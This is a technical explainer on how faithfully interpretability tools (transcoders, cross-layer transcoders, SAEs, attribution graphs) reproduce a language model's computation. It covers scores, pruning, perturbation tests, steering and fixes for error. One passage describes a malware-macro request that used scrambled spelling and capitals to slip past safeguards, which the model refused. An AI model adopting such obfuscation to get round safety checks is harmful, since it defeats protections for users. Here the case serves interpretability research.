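Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may not match the original model's computation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from the per-layer transcoders contains a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaces this chain with features in layer 1 that write to all the later layers, which removes six places where a missing feature could break the chain. But the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening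 each other from layer to layer, which the CLT graph can't show. If the original model works this way, the CLT graph describes it less accurately than the per-layer graph does, even though the CLT graph scores better.

### What the scores can miss

A high replacement score does not require interpretable features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) computed the score for graphs built from a model's own neurons. With all neurons included, the score is 1.0 because there are no error nodes. Neurons are usually hard to interpret, so a graph with a perfect score can still be hard to understand. Comparing neurons with transcoders is more useful when both have the same number of active units. With between 10 and 100 active, the Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than the neurons, but TopK transcoders did not.

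Taking absolute values can also make the errors look less important than they are. Suppose a node receives 5 and −4 from two features and 1 from an error node. The features' net contribution is 1, the same as the error's, so half of the node's input comes from the error. But the scores count 9 parts from features and 1 from the error. An error node may combine many missing features with opposite effects, but its edge shows only their net effect.

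An error with little variance can account for a large share of the edges, because edge weights are proportional to the error's length, while FVU is proportional to its square. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%, so its error is about a third as long as a typical deviation of the MLP output from its average ($\sqrt{0.115} \approx 0.34$).

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, who replicated and extended the method, found that reconstruction error and replacement score are closely related for transcoders of the same type, but that the relationship differs between types. For example, skip transcoders add a direct linear map from the MLP's input to its output, which lowers the reconstruction error. But the map also passes on errors from earlier layers, which don't count toward the replacement score. On GPT-2, skip transcoders reconstructed better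 than ordinary per-layer ones but generally scored no higher.

The replacement score can fall while the replacement model gets better at predicting the original model's output. Lindsey and colleagues trained GPT-2 skip transcoders further so that the replacement model, without error correction, would match the original's probabilities. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20 and the reconstruction error hardly changed, but the replacement score dropped from 0.723 to 0.705. Someone who relied on this score to choose transcoders for forecasting could therefore pick the worse ones.

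### What pruning does to the scores

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune such graphs by keeping only the most influential nodes, enough to account for 80% of the total influence. They then prune the remaining edges the same way, with a threshold of 98%. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

The features that pruning removes were still doing something in the model, so the scores of a pruned graph have to count them as unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues do this by adding the contribution of each removed feature to the error node at the same layer and position. In the small graph above, suppose that two features share the output's 0.7, one supplying 0.6 and the other 0.1, and that each still receives 80% of its input from the token. The scores are the same as before. If pruning removes the weaker feature,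 the output now receives 0.3 from error, and

$$\text{replacement} = 0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.58,$$

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{1 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.8}{1 + 0.6} \approx 0.74.$$

Ameisen and colleagues show how quickly this adds up on a prompt that asks for an acronym:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
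| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph of 55 nodes is small enough for a person to study, but it leaves 30% of the important input to those nodes unexplained. Only the part of this input that comes from features can be looked up in the full graph, and the rest comes from the transcoders' errors.

Researchers can reduce the number of features by training a sparser transcoder or by pruning a less sparse one. Lindsey and colleagues got the best replacement scores by combining the two. They recommend training with about 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest. This makes sense because pruning can be based on which features matter for the output on a given prompt, while a transcoder selects its active features without information about what that output will depend on.

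### Scores on open models in 2026

Published scores for open models now match or exceed Anthropic's from 2025. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a replacement score of 0.617 and completeness of 0.902 for a CLT on Qwen3-8B-Base, a much larger model with 36 layers.

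These scores coexist with large reconstruction errors. The Qwen CLT leaves 27% of the variance unexplained, more than twice the figure for Anthropic's 18-layer model, yet its completeness is higher. The models and prompts differ, which makes the scores hard to compare. Reversing the rough arithmetic above gives paths of about 4.7 steps for the Qwen CLT and 4.4 for the two smaller models, compared with 2.2 for Anthropic's CLT. Their graphs may really have longer paths, or the groups may compute completeness slightly differently, so a score of 0.90 is not necessarily better than 0.80.

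Comparisons within a single study are safer than comparisons across studies. Zhuo and colleagues compared two ways of distributing 360 active features over the 36 layers. One allowed 10 in every layer, and the other kept the 360 strongest across all layers. The second method moved features from the last layers to the middle ones, where the transcoder had left over 40% of the variance unexplained. Average FVU fell only from 27.6% to 27.1%, but the replacement score rose from 0.577 to 0.617. The last nine layers became less accurate, so reducing error seems to matter more for the graph in some layers than in others. Completeness rose much less, from 0.894 to 0.902, as expected if small improvements at each step multiply along a path.

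### When error nodes hide the computation

Average scores are a poor guide to any particular prompt. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a request for a malware macro that searches for passwords used scrambled spelling and capitals to get past the model's safeguards, but the model refused. The graph for this prompt shows features related to refusal just before the answer, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so researchers can't trace the refusal back to whatever the model recognized in the request.

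The original model read the scrambled text well enough to refuse, so the relevant information was in its activity. The CLT could not express that information, probably because the text was so unlike the CLT's training data. A researcher can see from this graph that the model refused through its refusal features, but not what activated them, and so has little basis for predicting whether the model would also refuse text scrambled differently. Prompts designed to get past safeguards are also likely to be unlike the training data.

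Lindsey and colleagues report that in many cases there are too many error nodes to trace the important circuits. A low completeness score on a prompt is a sign that its graph leaves out a lot.

A missing feature can also be ambiguous when the graph looks sensible. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to choose between "is" and "are" before it writes the number. The graphs often contained a feature for the coming number when it was 1, sometimes when it was 2 or 3, and less often when it was larger. Hanna and Ameisen could not tell whether the models represent small numbers differently or the transcoders had missed the features for larger ones.

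### When frozen attention hides it

Other graphs leave out the important step without producing an error node. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continued it with "Sally". This kind of copying, called induction, is a simple form of in-context learning, where a model picks up a pattern from its prompt.

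The graph has strong edges from "Sally" in the first sentence to "Sally" in the output. These edges are correct but explain very little, because they don't show why the model attended to "Sally" rather than to "visiting" or "sad". The attention pattern determined that, and the local replacement model reuses the pattern from the original run as a fixed input.

Neither score penalizes a graph for leaving attention unexplained. Freezing attention adds no error, and a direct edge from a token to the output counts as fully explained, so a graph with only that edge would score 1 on both. But the unexplained attention would matter a great deal to a forecast. If someone added a second aunt to the story, we couldn't use the graph for the original text to predict which name the model would choose.

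### Explaining attention with features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover attention. A model has many attention heads, each with its own pattern. A head gives each earlier position a score and then converts the scores into an attention pattern. In the simplest case, the score is

$$\text{score} = x_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_k,$$

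where $x_q$ is the residual stream at the position that is looking back, $x_k$ is the stream at the position it might attend to, and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix. Kamath and colleagues replaced each stream vector with a sum of SAE features, a bias and the reconstruction error, then multiplied out the product. The result is a list of pairs, each with one feature from either position and the amount that the pair adds to the score.

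For the Aunt Sally prompt, the researchers found that some attention heads at the second "Aunt" attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads had already carried information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", giving "Sally" a feature that marks it as the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers suppressed this feature in the relevant heads' attention scores, the model stopped copying "Sally" and suggested typical names for aunts.

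The reconstruction error enters the calculation of an attention score twice, once for each position. Suppose that features supply 80% of what a head reads at each position and errors supply 20%. Multiplying $(0.8 + 0.2)$ by $(0.8 + 0.2)$ gives 0.64 from pairs of features, 0.32 from pairs of a feature with an error, and 0.04 from pairs of errors, so 36% of the score would involve an error. The method also explains attention scores better than it explains the attention pattern, in which all the earlier positions compete for attention. To find out why a head did not attend to some other position, a researcher still has to look through the scores there by hand.

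Errors also determined which dictionaries Kamath and colleagues could use. An edge between distant layers can run through a huge number of combinations of attention heads, so they placed features at every layer to break the paths into short steps. They tried transcoder-like replacements for attention layers, and SAEs on the attention outputs combined with transcoders. In both cases, errors built up in the residual stream from layer to layer, and error nodes dominated the graphs. They chose SAEs on the residual stream instead, which reconstruct the true activation at each layer. With these SAEs, the edges run through the original MLPs again, so they are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. Standard tools had not adopted attention attributions by 2026, when Draye and colleagues still listed them as a next step for their library.

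Kamath and colleagues applied the extended graphs to a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The original graph explained the answer "B" only by an edge from the letter "B" in the list of options. With attention included, they found attention heads that detect a "correct answer" feature, which was active on 1945. Moving this feature to a different option changed the model's answer. They then tried to trace how the model had worked out that 1945 was correct. They found features for the year and for the end of the war, but error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens, and they could not follow the computation further.

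## How well replacement models predict outputs and responses to change

Researchers test a replacement model, which is a readable copy of the original model, in two ways. They can run it without error correction and compare its output with the original's, which tests how well it predicts what the original will write on a new prompt. Or they can use the local replacement model, whose output matches the original's by construction, make the same change inside both models, and compare how they respond. This tests how well it predicts the way the original's answer will change if someone suppresses or adds a concept.

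### Matching the top token without correction

The 50% match that Ameisen and colleagues report for their 18-layer model depends a good deal on the choice of prompts. They used short random passages from the Pile, excluding its books, for which the original model predicted the next word correctly but with less than 80% confidence. One prompt is from a patent text about an optical fiber. It ends with "optically", and the next word is "coupled".

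The two conditions probably push the result in opposite directions. The limit on confidence removes easy tokens, such as the second half of a familiar name, so agreement on ordinary text should be higher than 50%. But keeping only correct predictions favors tokens that are predictable from the text, and two models that predict text well will often agree on those. Agreement may be lower where the original model is wrong. Researchers need the copy most in those cases, because they can't predict the original's mistake from the right answer.

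Agreement rose with dictionary size, and CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has about 88 active features per token and a normalized reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, 235 of them active per token, and an error of 21.7%. This makes the error in Haiku nearly half as long as a typical deviation of the MLP output, compared with about a third in the 18-layer model. The 50% agreement applies only to the 18-layer model, and the difference in reconstruction error is not enough to calculate a figure for Haiku.

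### How errors compound from layer to layer

The 11.5% figure does not include the error that compounds when transcoders read a stream that earlier ones have altered, which may help explain why half of the answers change.

Let $h_\ell$ be the residual stream entering layer $\ell$ in the original model, and $h_\ell + d_\ell$ the stream entering the same layer in a replacement model built from per-layer transcoders. Leaving attention aside, the difference after that layer is

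$$d_{\ell+1} = d_\ell - e_\ell(h_\ell) + \left[\text{TC}_\ell(h_\ell + d_\ell) - \text{TC}_\ell(h_\ell)\right].$$

Here $e_\ell$ is the transcoder's ordinary reconstruction error. The term in brackets is the change in the transcoder's output when its input is altered. Training doesn't control this change, and it can be abrupt. If a feature has a threshold of 0.5 and its input falls from 0.52 to 0.49, the feature's whole contribution disappears. Attention adds further changes, since the uncorrected model computes its own attention patterns from the altered stream.

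Suppose each of 17 layers adds an error of length 1. If the errors point in unrelated directions and no layer reacts to them, the final difference is about $\sqrt{17} \approx 4.1$ long. If each layer also enlarges the difference it receives by 10%, the final length is about 10.8. If the errors also all point the same way, it is about 40. However, the residual stream gets longer with depth in many models, including the 18-layer one, so an early error becomes smaller relative to the stream unless later layers amplify it.

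*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) separates the effect of transcoders from the original network's own sensitivity in a test on the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. This model turns noise into a picture by running the same network four times. The network's first 19 blocks process text and image in separate streams, each with its own MLP. Mazur and colleagues replaced both MLPs in 16 of these blocks with transcoders (32 in total), without error correction, and left the other three blocks and the 38 later ones unchanged.

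On 512 prompts, the copy's compressed images had an average cosine similarity of 0.784 with the original's. The finished pictures that Mazur and colleagues show side by side have the same overall composition, object positions and style, and differ mostly in textures, small objects and sharp edges. So this copy would be good enough to predict whether a castle stands beside a pond, but not what its stonework looks like. The replacement was also only partial, and the 38 untouched blocks may have reduced or increased the error.

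Mazur and colleagues then added the errors back and used the corrected version for one of the four steps at a time. Apart from rounding in the computer's arithmetic, the corrected network should match the original exactly. The similarity was 1.000 when they substituted it at the last step, but fell to 0.985 when they substituted it at the first step and let the original network run the other three. The squared difference was also about 300 times as large with the first-step substitution. The later steps apparently magnify even rounding errors, and the reconstruction errors of these transcoders are far larger.

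### A match of 98.7%

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) appears to report a much closer match between replacement and original models than the 2025 study did. It examines assistants that extract facts from a conversation, decide whether to add new facts or update, delete or keep stored ones, and use them to answer questions in later conversations. For four Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, Mao and colleagues report that the replacement model's top token matched the original's in 97.3% to 98.7% of cases, with a KL divergence below 0.003 nats.

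They measured this on 50 prompts for each of the three operations. Every prompt ends with a fixed piece of structured text, so the next token is the first word of a fact, a decision or an answer. The decision has only four options. These prompts are a much narrower test than random passages from the Pile, but their narrowness alone doesn't seem enough to explain such a small divergence. Lindsey and colleagues' uncorrected replacement model for GPT-2 still had a KL divergence of 0.20 nats after they trained it specifically to match the original model's output.

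Mao and colleagues do not say whether the replacement model in this test included error terms. The one they build for their circuits does, and the match rates here look like those of a model with error terms. With 150 prompts per model, 98.7% means two answers differed and 97.3% means four did. Rounding could cause these differences where two tokens are nearly tied, and they ran everything in a 16-bit number format that rounds coarsely. The sparser transcoders also matched slightly better than the others, although they would normally reconstruct worse.

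In the smallest model, they found a circuit for deciding what to do with a stored fact, but none for extracting facts or answering from them. They argue that poor transcoders can't be the reason, since the replacement model matches the original on 98.7% of prompts. But if the replacement model included error terms, it would match about as well even with useless transcoders, and the missing circuits could still be in the reconstruction error.

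### Replacing attention as well

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced attention as well as the MLPs in Leela Chess Zero, a network that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They trained transcoders for the MLPs and, for attention, a sparse replacement with many small heads, only a few of which are active at each square. Every layer therefore has two sources of reconstruction error instead of one.

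The circuits that Lin and colleagues find avoid much of the compounding of errors because they don't depend on how the replacement model responds. To measure how a feature affects a move, they subtract the feature's contribution from the residual stream of the original network and let the original finish the computation. They measure effects between features in the same way. Reconstruction error can still hide a feature from this method. Each effect also requires a run of the original, so the method measures responses rather than predicting them.

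One of their positions also shows how a small change in probabilities can change the top choice. White can give checkmate with the queen at once, but the network gives that move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture and 26.1% for a third move. A copy that shifted just over 3.5 percentage points from the capture to the checkmate would have almost the same probabilities as the original but a different top move. That difference would count as an error in the copy, even though checkmate is the better move.

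### Perturbing the corrected model

Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how similarly the local replacement model and the original model respond to a perturbation. They measured it by perturbing the residual stream at one token in both models, with attention patterns frozen. For each later layer, they subtracted the unperturbed activity from the perturbed activity in each model and compared the two differences.

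They tried three kinds of disturbance: random directions, directions that a feature reads, and changes to an earlier feature. They consider the last the most realistic. A random direction may hardly affect either model, while the replacement is most sensitive to the directions that features read.

One layer after the disturbance, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Together, these figures also give a rough idea of the lengths. If the replacement's change is $r$ times as long as the original's and the cosine similarity is $c$, the normalized squared error is

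$$1 + r^2 - 2rc.$$

With $c = 0.8$, this can't be lower than 0.36, and it equals 0.4 when $r$ is 0.6 or 1.0. So the predicted change has about the right length or is somewhat too short, and most of the error comes from its direction. (Both figures are averages, so this is only approximate.)

Over the following layers, the direction of the predicted change gradually gets less accurate, and its length can be far off. Suppose the cosine similarity has fallen to 0.5 and the predicted change is three times as long as the actual one. The normalized squared error is then $1 + 9 - 3 = 7$, compared with 1 for predicting no change.

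Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization causes the errors in length. Suppose a disturbance doubles the length of the residual stream without changing its direction. The original model divides the stream by its new size, so the next layer receives the same vector as before. The local replacement model still divides by the old size, so the next layer receives a vector twice as long. The effect of a large disturbance can therefore grow from layer to layer in the replacement model, while normalization limits it in the original.

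CLTs with larger dictionaries reconstructed the 18-layer model's activity better, but the direction of their responses was slightly less accurate, and errors in the responses' length increased more. This is direct evidence that lower reconstruction error need not make a replacement model better at predicting the effects of a change. Per-layer transcoders had about the same cosine similarities as CLTs. Their squared error was lower one layer after the disturbance, but with the largest dictionaries it then grew slightly faster than the CLTs' error.

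### Does the graph predict which features matter?

The comparison above covers a model's whole response, but researchers usually ask a narrower question, such as which features would change most if they removed a particular one. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graph in turn and measured the effect on the features after it. These effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graph assigns to each pair of features, which is summed over all the paths between them.

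A Spearman correlation compares only rankings. If the graph puts three effects at 1, 2 and 3 and their true sizes are 1, 2 and 500, the correlation is a perfect 1. The comparison also ignored signs, because influence has none, so it didn't test whether a feature would go up or down. A correlation of 0.72 therefore means the graph is a fairly good guide to where the large effects will be, but it doesn't measure how well the graph predicts their sizes.

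On the same number of prompts, they also measured how much removing each feature changed the output probabilities. A feature's influence along all paths predicted this change best, followed by its direct edges to the output and then the strength of its activation. The longer paths in the graph evidently carry information about the original model.

Mazur and colleagues found similar correlations for their image generator. These averaged 0.66 to 0.69 over 30 target features, and the average was higher for larger graphs. Their test was stricter in one respect, because they removed each feature from the unmodified original network, where attention and normalization could change in response. But they compared only the 30 most influential features of each graph with one another, and they took their targets from an exploratory search for good case studies.

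### Why direct edges are almost bound to be confirmed

Part of the agreement in tests with frozen attention follows from how edges are calculated. Suppose feature A has an activation of 3 and feature B reads its contribution with a fixed weight of 0.5, so the edge between them is 1.5. If someone removes A from the original model, B's input falls by 1.5, because the experiment performs the same multiplication that produced the edge. Only addition and frozen attention lie between the two features, so there is no MLP whose response could differ from its transcoder's.

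How closely this holds depends on how researchers make the change. A CLT feature writes to many layers, and in the original model, its contribution at layer 2 may help cause its contribution at layer 3. Adding the change at both layers could therefore count the same effect twice. To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues compute the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, hold them fixed within that range, and let the original model run normally after it. If the range ends at the layer where B reads, the direct effect on B is guaranteed.

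Indirect effects are the real test of the graph's predictions. If the graph shows feature A exciting B and B exciting C, how a change to A affects C depends on how the original MLPs respond to the changed input. They may respond as the transcoders do, or previously inactive parts of the model may become active and compensate. Ameisen and colleagues say these indirect effects are the nontrivial part of what their experiments test. Their correlation of 0.72 combines direct and indirect effects, so it probably overstates how well the graph predicts effects over several steps.

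The individual case studies were usually successful, but they tested rather coarse claims. In most of them, Ameisen and colleagues changed a group of related features at once, checked whether other groups went up or down, and used the range of layers that gave the largest effect. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to add 36 and 59. When they reversed the features for the final digit 6, the features for a sum ending in 5 weakened, the ones for its approximate size mostly did not, and the answer changed from 95 to 98. The graph correctly predicted that the final digit would change, but not what it would change to. The 8 matches the final digit of 9 + 9, but reversing the features for the final digit 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

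### Why steering needs exaggerated strengths

Setting a feature to zero often has too little effect to remove a concept from the output, which suggests that the feature carries only part of the concept. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original activation to change the output noticeably. When they added a feature that wasn't active on a prompt, they often had to make it much stronger than it normally gets. In the example where the model completes an acronym with "DAG", the group for an A in second place contains only one feature. Reversing that feature had little effect on the output, and they had to set it to −5 times its original value.

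They suspect that the features do play the expected roles but that the experiments capture the mechanism incompletely. Reconstruction error would have this effect. Suppose a concept has a total strength of 10, of which the chosen feature supplies 2, related features supply 4, and the error supplies 4. Setting the chosen feature to zero leaves 8. To bring the total to zero, the feature has to be set to −4 times its original value, so that it contributes −8 and cancels the related features and the error.

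A large steering strength does not measure reconstruction error, because related features also make one necessary when reconstruction is perfect. Another cause may be the fixed range of layers, since steering leaves the feature's output to later layers unchanged.

Changing a feature may work only within a narrow range of strengths. Mazur and colleagues prompted an image generator for a red object on the left and a blue one on the right, then tried to move the red object by strengthening a feature for "right" and reversing one for "left". At 3 times the normal strength, 98.8% of images kept their composition. At 10 times, the red object moved to the right half in 85% of images. At 30 times, 59 of 80 images were damaged beyond recognition. The graph identified the right features, but the researchers had to find a strength that worked by trial and error.

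Amplifying a feature more doesn't always have a larger effect. Mao and colleagues amplified the features for extracting and recalling facts in a Qwen-3 model with 4 billion parameters. The model normally stored 84% of the relevant facts. This fell to 74% at 3 times the normal strength and 22% at 5 times, but was 87% at 10 times. Direct effects in an attribution graph are proportional to a feature's activation, so the graph gives no reason to expect this pattern. Predictions from a graph are most reliable for changes that keep the model near its normal activity, but those changes are often too small to alter the output.

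### Perfect reconstruction with the wrong mechanism

Ameisen and colleagues point out that even zero reconstruction error would not guarantee that the replacement model responds correctly. A CLT could reproduce every activation in its training data and still have learned a different function, which would give large errors on other inputs.

A one-week research project built a small case in which anyone can check this by hand. Its network has four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either 1 or −1. It has to determine whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer has four neurons, where ReLU replaces negative values with zero:

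$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \qquad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1),$$
$$g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \qquad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1).$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, exactly one of $e$ and $f$ is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The same goes for $c$ and $d$ with $g$ and $h$. The second layer has one neuron,

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1),$$

which is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 if not. The network therefore needs two steps, and the second uses only the results of the first.

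The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure toward sparsity, it reconstructed both layers perfectly using only eight features, all in the first layer, which acted like entries in a lookup table. Four of them detected the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and each wrote the correct values of $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ to the first layer and the correct value of $i$ to the second. Per-layer transcoders, which can't write to later layers, learned a second-layer feature that reads $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real neuron does.

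A graph built from this CLT would have no error, so its completeness and replacement scores would both be 1. But it would fail a perturbation test. For the input $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, $e$, $g$ and $i$ are all 1. If someone sets $e$ to zero between the layers, the original network computes $\text{ReLU}(0 + 1 - 1) = 0$, and its answer changes to no. In the CLT, $i$ comes straight from the first layer, so the predicted answer is still yes.

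### Why training favors the shortcut

The researchers argue that training favors this outcome. Describing both steps takes at least one active feature in each layer, while the shortcut takes a single feature for each input whose answer is yes. Training penalizes active features, but it adds little or no penalty when an existing feature writes to one more layer.

TopK does not penalize a feature for writing to more layers. Anthropic's penalty depends on the length of what a feature writes, measured over all the layers together. A feature that writes equally strongly to 16 layers has a combined length of $\sqrt{16} = 4$ times that of a feature writing to one, while 16 separate features would incur 16 times the penalty. The penalty also levels off for strong features, which further favors using one feature across many layers over using separate features.

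The same pattern appears in language models, although the true mechanism there is unknown. In a CLT that the researchers trained on GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. On Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the influence in CLT graphs came from features in the first two layers, whereas in graphs from per-layer transcoders the influence was spread fairly evenly across all layers.

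They also compared the two kinds of graph on the MIT software license, which Gemma 2 2B has memorized. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model continues with "sell". The per-layer graph contains features for words about selling and for lists of present-tense verbs. Mildly reversing the verb features changed the model's output from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a license they had made up. They found no counterpart to these features in the CLT graph, so that graph makes the completion look like pure memorization.

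The two graphs lead to different forecasts of what would happen if someone replaced the listed verbs with others. The per-layer graph suggests that the model would still continue with a present-tense verb, while the CLT graph gives no reason to expect this. The experiment with the made-up license favors the per-layer graph. But one commenter thought this case might show only that one CLT had missed one feature, and the researchers call their evidence from Gemma suggestive. Ameisen and colleagues' measurements also count against the claim that skipping steps is the main source of wrong responses. If it were, CLTs should have done clearly worse than per-layer transcoders in the perturbation tests on the 18-layer model, but their cosine similarities were about the same.

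### Does the mechanism matter if the output is right?

Another commenter objected that the small example never shows the CLT giving a wrong answer. The commenter argued that faithfulness is about unfamiliar inputs, so the researchers should test values other than 1 and −1 to see whether the CLT's output differs from the original model's.

A hypothetical lookup feature shows how that could happen. Suppose it adds up $a - b + c - d$, stays off if the sum is below 3, and otherwise writes a quarter of the sum to $i$. For $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, the sum is 4 and the feature correctly writes 1. For the other 15 inputs, the sum is at most 2, so the feature stays off and other features handle them. If $a$ is changed to 0.5, the original network gives $e = 0.5$ and $g = 1$, so $i = 0.5$. The lookup feature's sum is 3.5, so it writes 0.875.

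The researchers liked the suggestion but did not accept that faithfulness depends only on behavior on unfamiliar inputs. They answered that two programs might both multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would match on every input, but a description of how one works would be false of the other. The commenter replied that unfaithful circuits matter only insofar as they lead to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs.

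The commenter's standard seems right to me for predicting what a model will write on a new prompt, but it is too weak for predicting what happens after someone changes the model's internals. Suppose one program multiplies by the school method and another by counting up one unit at a time. If the step that carries a digit stops working, the school method starts to give wrong products, while the counting program is unaffected because it never carries. Someone who had the wrong description of a program would predict the wrong failure, even though the two programs had agreed on every input until then.

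## Ways to reduce the error and what each one costs

The simplest way to make a replacement more accurate is to let more features be active. It then drops fewer weak features. Engels and colleagues found that this also reduces the nonlinear part of the error, which hardly shrinks when the dictionary gets wider.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) gives an idea of how much a higher L0 improves the output. It uses sparse transcoders to imitate how extra reasoning training changed the MLPs of a 7-billion-parameter model. When the old MLPs are combined with the rest of the reasoning model, the hybrid's next token differs from the reasoning model's 28.5% of the time. Adding transcoders reduces this to 13.6% with an L0 of 0.1 and to 9.2% with an L0 of 10. Retraining the MLPs without sparsity reduces it to 8.5%, so the transcoders with the higher L0 come close to the limit.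 Their task is easier than that of most transcoders, because they imitate only the change and leave the old MLPs in place, unexplained.

The drawback of a denser code is that it uses more active features to describe each token. Pruning can remove some of them afterwards, but only for one prompt at a time.

### Training on the output

Ordinary training gives priority to whatever is large in the activation, even if later layers barely respond to it. Braun and colleagues instead trained SAEs inside GPT-2 small. They replaced the activation with the SAE's output, ran the remaining layers, and minimized the KL divergence from the original probabilities plus an L1 penalty. They called the results end-to-end SAEs. Three of their SAEs for layer 6 have similar effects on the loss:

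| Training target | Active features per token | Features in use | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needed about two and a half times as many active features as the SAE trained on the output alone. At the same L0, both kinds of end-to-end SAE caused less than 45% of the loss increase that ordinary SAEs did. Giving the ordinary SAEs a wider dictionary or twice as much data did not noticeably help.

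End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long in these experiments, but the increase can be much larger. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, gives the example of training six SAEs on a model's middle layer. Ordinary training runs the first half of the model once and reuses the activations for all six SAEs. End-to-end training takes about four times as much computation per pass, uses the whole model instead of half, and needs separate passes for each SAE. Running the model can therefore take up to $4 \times 2 \times 6 = 48$ times as much computation.

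The SAE trained on the output alone was also less faithful to the original model. It left the activations in every later layer much further from their original values than the ordinary SAE did. The model may therefore have been computing the right output in a different way, for instance by using a transformation in a later layer that normally does something else. The features also changed from one random seed to another.

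To keep the computation in later layers similar to the original model's, Braun and colleagues added the squared differences from the original activations in all those layers to the training loss. This reduced the errors in the last few layers to almost the same level as the ordinary SAE's, but required about nine more active features per token.

### A short fine-tune after ordinary training

Karvonen found that most of this training is unnecessary. An SAE can learn from squared error as usual and switch to a combined loss for the last 25 million tokens, which is 0.5 to 10% of a typical training run:

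$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction. The training code recalculates $\alpha$ for every batch and treats it as a constant. If the squared error is 200 and the KL divergence is 0.4, $\alpha$ is 500 and the two terms count equally. The total is still 200, so a sparsity penalty tuned for ordinary training keeps its relative weight.

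The fine-tune removed 20 to 50% of the rise in cross-entropy, so a rise of 0.15 nats would fall to between 0.075 and 0.12. On Gemma 2 2B, the fine-tune did worse than full end-to-end training with 20 active features per token, but matched or beat it with 40, 80 and 160, in about half the time. With 160, training on squared error alone was about as good as full end-to-end training, so the choice of objective seems to matter most when very few features are active.

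As loss fell in SAEs with an L1 penalty, single features became better at detecting named concepts, and it became easier to change one attribute of a city, such as its country, without changing others. But deleting features became a less effective way to remove a misleading correlation from a classifier.

Other small corrections gave similar gains, and combining them added little. Adapters placed after the encoder gave about 60% of the fine-tune's improvement, and an extremely small adapter on the SAE itself gave more than half. Karvonen suggests that ordinary SAEs share an easily corrected source of error.

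The source is not obvious. If the decoder already gives the smallest squared error possible for the encoder's feature activations, the error is uncorrelated with every feature activation, so no further linear map of those activations can reduce it. This is true in every direction, so such a map can't reduce the weighted error $e^{\top}Fe$ from the formula for KL divergence either, provided that $F$ is the same on every token. A linear adapter can therefore help only if some tokens are more sensitive than others, if the errors are too large for the formula to hold, or if the decoder was not already optimal. Gao and colleagues found that encoders get feature strengths wrong, which is some evidence for the last possibility.

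### Adapting the model to its SAE

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) keeps the SAE fixed and changes the language model around it using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA adds the product $AB$ of two thin matrices to each weight matrix $W$ and trains only $A$ and $B$. The training minimizes the KL divergence between the adapted model with the SAE and the original model without it.

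Fine-tuning the model with LoRA removed 30 to 55% of the rise in loss caused by inserting the Gemma Scope SAEs, leaving a rise of 0.01 to 0.17 nats after only 15 million tokens of training. It reached the same loss as end-to-end SAEs 2 to 20 times faster, although on Llama-3.2-1B the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower loss. Karvonen's fine-tune did slightly better than LoRA without changing the model.

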